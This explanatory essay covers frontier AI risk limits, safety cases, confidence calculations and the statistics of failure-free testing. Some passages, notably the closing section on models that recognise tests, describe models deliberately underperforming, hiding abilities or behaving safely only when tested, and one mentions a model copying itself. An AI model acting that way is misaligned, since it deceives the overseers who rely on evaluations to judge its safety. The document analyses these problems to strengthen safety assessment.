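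A national process of this kind suits reactors better than AI models. The NRC's goal for individuals covers people within a mile of the plant, and nearly all of them can vote in the country that licensed it. A model released in California can help someone attack a hospital in Kenya or start an epidemic anywhere. Even a limit that the American public had debated and approved would impose a risk on billions of people who had no say in it. An international limit would answer that objection, but governments would first have to agree on a number, which they have not managed even for the transport of dangerous chemicals.

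## Safety cases and the confidence they can support

A limit on risk is of little use unless someone can show that a model stays within it. Operators in nuclear power, aviation and several other industries use safety cases to show that their systems are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. They spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made engineers doubt the older approach, which required companies to follow design rules but not to assess whether the whole plant was safe.

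AI developers have started to adopt safety cases. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, for example, a model that reaches one of the company's capability thresholds can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary model. The sketch's objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in 10 million a year. Extending HSE's limit for accidents with 50 deaths to 1,000 deaths, with a slope of −1, would make the allowed chance 20 times lower. The sketch's objective is 100 times stricter than that extended limit.

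The argument is that the model lacks the abilities to cause such an event, even if it tried. The evidence includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, a consultation with experts about which abilities would be dangerous, test results, a report by outside red-teamers and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release. The case covers a model that anyone with a free account can use online, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. It leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools and for some further training. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

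Developers most easily leave out the argument. If a model fails 200 hacking tasks, that is evidence, but the developer still has to explain why it means criminals could not use the model for a serious attack. Feakins and colleagues find this step missing from a published template for cybersecurity, which goes straight from test evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

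A safety case also has to justify the developer's rules. Showing that a model is below the capability thresholds in the developer's framework isn't enough, because the thresholds may be in the wrong place. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof falls on the developer.

The sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to do damage. That argument no longer works for the most capable models in at least one area, cybersecurity, where OpenAI's Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold. The developer of such a model can instead argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm (a control argument), or that the model can do harm but won't (a trustworthiness argument). Both arguments depend on the failure rate of the safeguards or the model, which may be very low but not zero.

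Aircraft engineers can make a safety case more easily than AI developers, because they design a system to a specification and can work through how each part might break. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also update the model without notice, and the company's safety case may then no longer describe the system in use.

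### The claim and the confidence in it

Suppose a developer claims, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in a million uses of its model lead to harm. One in a million is the claimed limit on how often the model causes harm, and 95 percent is how much the developer trusts its argument for that limit. More testing might raise the developer's confidence to 99 percent without changing the limit.

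*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95 percent confident in this one. A developer making a claim about a new kind of model has no such record from which to calculate a figure.

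A developer can be more confident in a safety claim if the claim is weaker. It may seriously doubt that a model poses no cyber risk, but be fairly sure that the chance of an attack costing more than $10 billion is below 1 percent. It could be almost certain that the chance is below 50 percent, but that claim is too weak to be reassuring. A confidence figure can therefore be interpreted only alongside the exact claim it applies to.

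Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate such a figure using Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and assessing the doubts about them. They applied it to the cybersecurity template that Feakins and colleagues criticise. The template's main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". That claim rests on two narrower ones: that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Further claims and evidence support these.

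The researchers took a small fragment of this case, with seven components, and asked how sure a developer must be of each one to be 95 percent sure of the whole. The answer was 99.3 percent. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate this. One multiplies the confidence in the components:

0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 ≈ 0.952

The other method adds up the doubts. Seven components with a doubt of 0.7 percent each give a total doubt of 4.9 percent, which leaves 95.1 percent confidence.

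A complete safety case has far more than seven components. The table shows the result of the multiplication for the fragment and for an invented case ten times its size.

| Confidence in each component | Overall, 7 components | Overall, 70 components |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 70 percent | 3 percent |
| 99 percent | 93 percent | 49 percent |
| 99.3 percent | 95 percent | 61 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99.3 percent | 93 percent |

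Both methods assume that the argument fails if any component fails. Multiplying also assumes that the components fail independently, which may not be true. If all seven rely on the model having shown its full abilities in the tests, they will tend to fail together, and confidence in the whole argument could be nearly as high as confidence in its weakest component. Adding up the doubts won't overstate overall confidence, however the components are connected, but it can be much too pessimistic. With 95 percent confidence in each of seven components, it gives 65 percent overall, when the true figure could be as high as 95 percent.

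Barrett and colleagues note that a different structure might do better, such as several separate arguments for the same claim. Two independent arguments that each justify 90 percent confidence would together justify 99 percent, because both would have to fail. The gain shrinks if the arguments share an assumption. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model hid its abilities, and this would invalidate both arguments, the overall doubt can't fall below 5 percent, however strong the arguments are otherwise.

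If a component of a safety case fails, the argument no longer supports the main claim, but the claim may still be true by luck or for some other reason. A developer with 95 percent confidence in its safety case is therefore not accepting a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Where the numbers come from

Most of the inputs to a safety case come from expert judgement. Tests can show how a model did on a set of tasks, and statistics can bound its failure rate under the same conditions. But the case also depends on claims that no test covers: that the tasks resemble what criminals would attempt, that the developer has thought of every important route to harm, and that nobody will find a much better way to use the model next year. Experts have to estimate the probability that each of these claims is true.

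An expert who is 99.3 percent sure should be wrong about once in 140 such judgements. Checking whether experts are that reliable would require hundreds of similar judgements with known outcomes, and frontier AI is too new to have provided them. Barrett and colleagues expect that confidence this high would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. They caution that their result holds for one fragment with one structure.

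In the Delphi method, experts estimate a probability separately, see the group's estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. One proposal is to replace the experts with language models, so that an outsider can repeat the exercise and read all the reasoning, which is seldom possible with a committee. A repeatable procedure can still give a wrong answer, however, and models trained on much the same text could share the same mistake.

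Other industries avoid some of this work by using standards. DO-178C, for aircraft software, sets out how much checking a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves when they have done enough checking.

Barrett and colleagues still think the exercise is worth doing, because the search for numbers exposes weak points in the argument. They recommend that outsiders look for flaws in the case, and that developers rank the suspected flaws by how much each could reduce confidence, how likely it is to be real and how much work it would take to resolve. A developer could benefit from this process without believing the final percentage.

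### A flawed argument and a tiny risk

In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about six. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, and more careful arithmetic would not have corrected that error.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what such errors mean for very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted partly by the debate over whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out or because someone miscalculates. The risk that people actually face has to include these possibilities:

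total risk = chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound + chance the argument is flawed × risk if it is flawed

Suppose a developer calculates that a release has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and in that case the risk is one in a thousand:

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the developer refined its calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. Reducing the chance of a flaw from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would cut the total to about one in a million.

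A second argument can lower the estimated risk even more. If it has a 1 percent chance of being wrong even when the first argument is wrong, both fail in only one case in 10,000. With the same one-in-a-thousand risk when both fail, the total falls to about one in 10 million. A developer that wants to support a very low risk estimate should therefore work on a second argument, and on evidence that it is independent of the first, before refining the original estimate.

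Critics can object that the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess. A model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, and many errors are harmless or lead to an overestimate of the risk. If the risk were still one in a billion when the argument failed, the flaw wouldn't matter. But a developer relying on that lower figure has to give a reason for it that doesn't depend on the flawed argument, such as years of experience with similar models.

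Barrett and colleagues write that the belief that a system is safe depends on both the claim and the confidence in it, but they don't specify how to combine the two. The calculation above does this, but it needs a third number, the risk if the argument is wrong. Suppose the limit is one in 10 million a year, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and confidence in the safety case is 95 percent. Even if there were no risk when the argument is sound, the model would meet the limit only if the risk with a flawed argument were at most one in 500,000 a year. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, 95 percent confidence is not nearly enough unless there are other grounds for thinking that the risk is small.

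### Confidence and missing threats

Collman, Rogero and Brewer object in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI companies haven't attempted this kind of accounting. They published the paper through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence, but they speak only for themselves. They reviewed versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025. No framework stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities.

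Collman and colleagues' most damaging criticism concerns threats that nobody has listed. Anthropic's March 2025 framework called for a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations carried substantial risk. Yet the company left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand that ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is not evidence of low risk. Anthropic would need a reason to think the chance of a catastrophe from persuasion was below some stated figure.

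This objection limits the confidence a safety case can support, because every safety case depends on the claim that its list of threats is complete enough. If a developer is 90 percent sure of that claim, it can't be more than 90 percent sure of the whole argument, even with perfect evidence about every threat on the list. Completeness is also hard to test, as Li and colleagues found with software agents.

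Collman and colleagues also criticise companies for treating test results as if they showed everything a model can do. A test shows only the minimum, because a user may later find a better method and a capable model may underperform on purpose. Such gaps are more dangerous when there are attackers than when the only risk is accidents. If a defence covers 99 percent of the ways into a system, an attacker who can search for the remaining 1 percent will often get in.

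Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers for unknown threats so that others can dispute them. A company could object that any such number would be invented, and they accept that the first ones may be guesses. They compare the companies with NASA, which often publishes estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. The case for publishing is good, but people can trust a published guess more than they should, especially once a regulator has written it into a form. Giving a range, with reasons for both ends, would be more honest than giving a single figure. Some details of the criticism are also out of date, since companies have revised their frameworks and Anthropic now publishes risk reports that outsiders review.

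### Safety engineers' objections

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the field that invented safety cases, think AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the method. Engineers begin a safety case before they build anything and maintain it until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to deploy, when the model already exists and the company wants to release it. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe because of choices its designers made over many years, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

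Knowing how a system was built matters most when failures are rare. A test flight would almost never reveal a fault that occurs once in a billion hours, so engineers have to rely on knowing how they built the aircraft. An AI developer could similarly remove dangerous biology from a model's training data and document what it removed. The developer would then have reason to expect the model to lack this knowledge, even on questions that no tester asked, though it would still have to check that the model hadn't picked up the knowledge elsewhere.

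A safety case written at the end can also become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, report that critics in other industries say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. Most practitioners believe they do, but serious accidents are so rare that it would take a very long time to prove either side right.

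### Pacing by safety case

By autumn 2026, many people in the AI industry wanted to use safety cases to control the speed of progress as well as individual releases. Under this plan, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model would not cause harm or escape human control. If it failed, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

Westover (2026) argues against the plan in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. One objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects that companies would keep taking the same risks, but with the auditors' approval.

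Even if auditors could identify every dangerous deployment, other problems would remain. Thieves might steal an unreleased model or the methods for building it. Waiting to stop until a model is nearly too dangerous also leaves little room for error. And companies might choose not to release models, or not to test them on tasks where they could misbehave, to avoid producing evidence that would stop their work.

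Westover also worries that the plan might stop development for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary get ahead. Without an agreed standard of proof, an auditor could grant too many approvals or too few, or treat two companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Until researchers develop better methods of assessment, Westover would prefer simple rules that need no risk estimate, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research.

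These objections are stronger against relying on safety cases as the only check on AI development than against using them to decide on a single release. A company about to release a model has to judge the risk somehow, and after a six-month delay it would still have to decide whether to go ahead. But the warning about approval still applies. If no one can yet write a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, an honest reviewer should reject nearly all such cases, and a high approval rate would be a reason to distrust the reviewers.

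### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI concedes part of the criticism in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. It describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The company still wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. As safety engineers recommend, this moves the safety argument from release to the earlier training stage, some way before Westover's cliff.

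The guidelines also set out how people should challenge the safety case. According to 卜's Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and assesses the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

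Giving each reviewer a veto can catch many more flawed safety cases than a majority vote if the reviewers think independently. Suppose a case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has an even chance of noticing it. At least one will notice it 87.5 percent of the time, but a majority will do so only half the time. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer would wrongly reject a sound case 10 percent of the time, the company would needlessly stop about 27 percent of its sound runs. The true gain from vetoes is probably smaller than in this example, because three executives of one company who read the same documents and face the same deadline are unlikely to be that independent.

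The dissenting report resembles a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, which some AI researchers want reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. But Barrett and colleagues want challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. That seems reason enough to have a formal dissent, even if it is a poor substitute for the safety case.

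The value of such a report depends on whether employees feel free to write a damaging one. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company's abrupt dismissal of all three had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. A dissenter who works for the same managers as the training team has more to lose than an outsider, and OpenAI could reduce that problem by having outsiders write some of the reports.

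### Safety cases and decision rules

In principle, a safety case can support either an expected-harm rule or a worst-case rule, because the developer can choose any objective. Buhl and colleagues use a risk threshold. A developer could instead try to show that expected harm is below a stated number of deaths, that CVaR is below a maximum, or that no scenario on a list can end in catastrophe. Lee and colleagues include a pattern for marginal risk, in which the developer argues that its system is no worse than an existing one.

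The same safety case can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on the developer's decision rule. Suppose the developer in the release example argues that a full release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe. The developer is 95 percent confident in the argument and estimates a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. A restricted release carries a tenth of the risk either way. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.0005 for a full release and 0.00005 for a restricted one. Full release is worth about 90 units and restricted release 59, so a developer that maximises expected value chooses full release. A developer that limits the chance of catastrophe to 0.0001 can choose only the restricted release or withhold the model. A developer using maxmin expected utility also chooses the restricted release, because the two options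 are worth −100 and 40 if the argument is flawed. Under maximin, the developer withholds the model, since some chance of catastrophe remains even if the argument is sound.

In practice, safety cases lean towards caution in some ways. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, so missing evidence counts against release. The usual objective is to keep risk below a threshold, without weighing the model's benefits. Claims that a model poses "no risk of novel cyberattacks", or that something holds "in any realistic setting", are close to worst-case claims, and a single counterexample can refute them.

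But a yes-or-no verdict can also make a developer less cautious than a calculation of expected harm would. If the developer decides that 95 percent confidence is enough and then treats its claim as true, it will value the full release at 99.98 units instead of 90. The difference of about 10 units is the expected harm from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the loss were 2 million instead of 20,000, the developer would value the full release at 98 units when it was actually worth about −900.

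OpenAI's vetoes also add a worst-case element. If each reviewer judges a run by expected value, the company goes ahead only when the most pessimistic reviewer finds it worthwhile. This works like maxmin expected utility with the reviewers' beliefs as the set of distributions, though the set is limited to the beliefs of people OpenAI chose as reviewers.

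## What tests without a failure can show

Many safety cases rest on a series of tests in which the model never failed. Such a series can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't prove that the rate is zero. Running more tests tightens the bound, but whether the bound is meaningful depends on how the developer chose, ran and graded the tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance of failing another. The model passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* tests with this probability:

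chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the failure rate that makes this chance exactly 5 percent. With any higher rate, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

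With 95 percent confidence, a model's failure rate is at most about 3 divided by the number of tests run without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 such tests, the bound is one in 1,000, and a model with that rate would fail a million times in a billion uses. A developer needs about 300 million clean tests to show that a model meets the earlier limit of one failure in 100 million queries. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the developer needs about 460 million. If the model fails once during the tests, the developer needs about 474 million in total for 95 percent confidence.

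A model that just meets the limit has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 million tests without a failure, while a model ten times safer has a 74 percent chance. More efficient sampling can reduce the number of tests, but it requires further assumptions.

### How much depends on prior beliefs

The 95 percent means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all the tests. It is not the probability that the tested model's failure rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, a developer needs Bayesian statistics. The developer assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing, which is called a prior distribution, and then updates them with the results.

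The table shows four priors and what 3,000 clean tests do to each of them. The limit is again one failure in 100 million.

| Prior | Chance of meeting the limit, before tests | Chance after 3,000 clean tests | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.000001 percent | 0.003 percent | 1 in 1,000 |
| Jeffreys | 0.006 percent | 0.6 percent | 1 in 1,600 |
| Even over powers of ten, down to 1 in 10 billion | 20 percent | 32 percent | 1 in 7,700 |
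| Even over powers of ten, down to 1 in 100 billion billion | 60 percent | 74 percent | 1 in 32,000 |

The uniform prior gives almost the same bound as the rule of three, but few people would hold it, because it makes a failure rate between 50 and 51 percent as likely as one between 0 and 1 percent. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for pass-or-fail data, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent. Under the last two priors, a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as one between 10 and 100 percent.

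With the same test results, the chance that the model meets the limit ranges from almost zero to about three in four, depending on the prior. The last two priors differ only in the lowest rate they allow, and 3,000 tests cannot show which of those rates is right. After 300 million tests without a failure, all four priors would give at least a 95 percent chance. The choice of prior therefore matters most when a developer has run far too few tests.

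### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few developers could defend a complete prior, but some could defend part of one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a method for such cases called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, for example 90 percent confidence that a system meets an engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the method uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

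Suppose the goal *g* is a failure rate of one in 10 billion and the limit *L* is one in 100 million. If the developer is 90 percent confident that the model meets the goal, the least favourable prior puts that 90 percent exactly at the goal. It puts the other 10 percent just above the limit, because an unsafe model with that rate is the hardest to expose by testing. For small rates, the result after *n* clean tests is:

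odds that the model meets the limit ≈ odds before testing × e^(*n* × (*L* − *g*))

The odds before testing are 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1, so the developer needs about 75 million clean tests, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. With 50 percent prior confidence, it would need 297 million, and with 10 percent it would need 519 million. An ordinary test set of 3,000 clean tests would raise the confidence only from 90 percent to 90.0003 percent.

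This is a worst-case rule within statistics, related to maxmin expected utility. Evidence can change its result only if the developer starts with some justified belief. If the set contained every possible prior, the worst one would assign probability 1 to the model exceeding the limit, and no number of tests without a failure could change that.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior depends on the question, so a prior that is conservative for one purpose can be far too optimistic for another. In the example, a developer estimating expected harm needs the average failure rate. After 3,000 clean tests, the prior that was least favourable for the limit gives an average of about one in a billion. But the stated beliefs also allow the doubtful 10 percent to be placed at a failure rate of about one in 2,900, which 3,000 tests could easily miss. The average is then about one in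 76,000. Over a billion uses, the first average implies about one failure and the second about 13,000.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aircraft engineers had to interpret tests without failures long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They showed that someone with no prior opinion about a program who sees it run for some period without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, an observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

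A strong prior belief reduces the amount of testing needed, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. In one example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and an observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Before the test began, the observer must already have given the program a 46 percent chance of lasting that long.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found each kind too weak. If a team has built ten systems and all ten met the requirement, their formula gives a probability of 11/12, or 92 percent, that the next one will too. Even that is generous, because it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In some large systems, about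 a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so tests passed before the fix become weaker evidence that the system is reliable.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* in 1993. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of over a million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days. The exception doesn't cover flight control systems, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

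Language models are easier to test in large numbers than flight control systems because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The 300 million queries needed to test for a failure rate of one in 100 million are less than a third of a day's traffic for a service that answers a billion queries a day. The number of queries alone therefore doesn't make such a test of a chatbot's answers impossible. The impossibility results apply more strongly to long tasks, where one test may take hours, and to catastrophes that depend on what people do with an answer.

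Engineers can also avoid the problem by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. A developer can show a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 with 30,000 tests without a failure. The developer might then add a filter that misses at most one harmful answer in 10,000, multiply the two rates and claim a combined rate of one in 100 million.

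The multiplication works only if the model and the filter fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption on 27 separately written versions of a program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, presumably in part because some inputs were hard for everyone. A model and a filter might both miss the same unusual wording, and an attacker will look for wordings that defeat both. To show the combined rate without assuming independence, the developer again needs 300 million tests.

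### The miles that self-driving cars need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them, at least for deaths and injuries.

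Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) pointed out in reply, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that a fleet of that size is already mass operation, whereas Kalra and Paddock had asked what a company can show before it gets permission for mass operation. Strigini conceded that the calculation assumes the cars and their surroundings stay the same, when they normally change. But Strigini defended it as a check on overconfident claims, because evidence that is insufficient even under ideal conditions is certainly insufficient under real ones.

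Zhao and colleagues replied instead that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Suppose a company is 90 percent confident, from its design and earlier checks, that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Conservative Bayesian inference then requires 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the company starts with only 10 percent confidence, it needs 476 million. The advantage of high initial confidence disappears once people die. In a comparison that assumes 43 deaths, the classical method requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the cars' death rate is slightly lower than that of human drivers, while the conservative method requires 79 billion.

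They also considered a company that updates the software after 69 million clean miles. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If it is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if it is 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the company has replaced its strong belief about the old version with a weaker one about the new version. AI developers update their models often, and a new model that is better on average can still be worse in some rare situation.

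Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles as of 2016. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It also reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. An independent study of about 50 million of the company's miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

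This is strong evidence about crashes and injuries, which are frequent enough to count. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. The cars also drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) reports, so the figures don't show how the cars would perform elsewhere.

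Waymo gathered most of this evidence during operation rather than in testing before release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a formal version of such gradual expansion, called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation at one stage justifies a prediction about the next. For someone with no prior opinion of the system's reliability, each stage justifies only a small expansion. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a million uses without a failure give 95 percent confidence that about the next 53,000 will also be free of failures. A developer can learn about ordinary failures by starting with a restricted release, but it can't safely learn about catastrophes by waiting for the first one.

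### Independent tests and realistic tests

For language models, the number of tests is often less of a problem than how much evidence each test adds. A developer that writes 30 scenarios and rewords each of them 100 times has 3,000 tests. If the model reacts in the same way to every wording of a scenario, the developer has in effect tested only 30 cases, and the upper bound on the chance of failure is about one in 10 instead of one in 1,000. Angell and colleagues found that rewording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so the right bound is probably somewhere between the two. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated, so an assessor can allow for correlation without knowing how strong it is.

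The rule of three also bounds the failure rate only for queries like those in the test. Suppose one real query in 1,000 is of a kind the developer left out, such as a request in a rare language or a new method of attack. The model might fail on all of them, so its failure rate in use could be as high as one in 1,000, even after 300 million clean tests. To claim a failure rate of at most one in 100 million from clean tests alone, the developer would have to show that at most one real query in 100 million is of a kind the tests leave out.

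No developer can know its future users that well. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and the users of a chatbot vary much more than computer centres did. Even realistic simulations can give very inaccurate estimates, as with the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. If a bound from clean tests were wrong by the same factor, 3,000 tests would support a bound of only about one in 48.

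### Graders that miss failures

Someone also has to decide whether each answer was a failure. Grading 300 million answers at one minute each would take 5 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,500 people. Developers therefore leave most of the grading to programs, often other language models, and these make mistakes.

If a grader catches a share *s* of the failures, the developer sees failures at a rate of *s* × *p*. A clean run shows only that this product is below 3/*n*, so:

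upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / (*s* × *n*)

A grader that misses half the failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 tests with no reported failure, the rate could be as high as one in 500, which would mean two million failures in a billion uses.

| Share of failures that the grader misses | Upper bound after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to show 1 in 100 million |
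|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 300 million |
| 50 percent | 1 in 500 | 600 million |
| 90 percent | 1 in 100 | 3 billion |
| 99 percent | 1 in 10 | 30 billion |

The developer also has to measure the grader's miss rate, but has few examples of rare failures to test it on. If the developer plants 20 known failures and the grader catches 10, the best estimate is that it catches half. But with 95 percent confidence, the developer can say only that it catches at least about 30 percent. Using that lower figure raises the bound after 3,000 tests to about one in 300. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, such as subtly wrong advice based on an error the grader also makes, *s* is zero for that kind and more tests won't help.

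False alarms are another problem. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would flag about 30,000 in a run of 300 million, and people would have to check them all before calling the run clean. A tired reviewer could easily dismiss a real failure among them.

Even when the grading is correct, the records may lack the detail an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can't tell which failure happened. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A chatbot's log has the same weakness if it counts needless refusals and harmful answers together. Salako and Muhammad's analysis assumes that every failure in the log is correctly labelled, so grading errors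 would add to the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, unlike a program that controls an aircraft. This threatens the evidence from tests more than the other problems do, because a model may behave most safely while it is being tested.

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of the tests and never fails those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 10 percent provide any evidence, so 3,000 clean tests count as 300, and the bound on the failure rate is one in 100. If the grader also misses half the failures, those 300 count as 150, and the bound is one in 50. Even that bound is too low if the tests the model doesn't recognise are mostly the harmless ones. A request for help with a biological weapon, or an unguarded chance to copy itself to another computer, may look like a test because it so rarely happens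 in real use.

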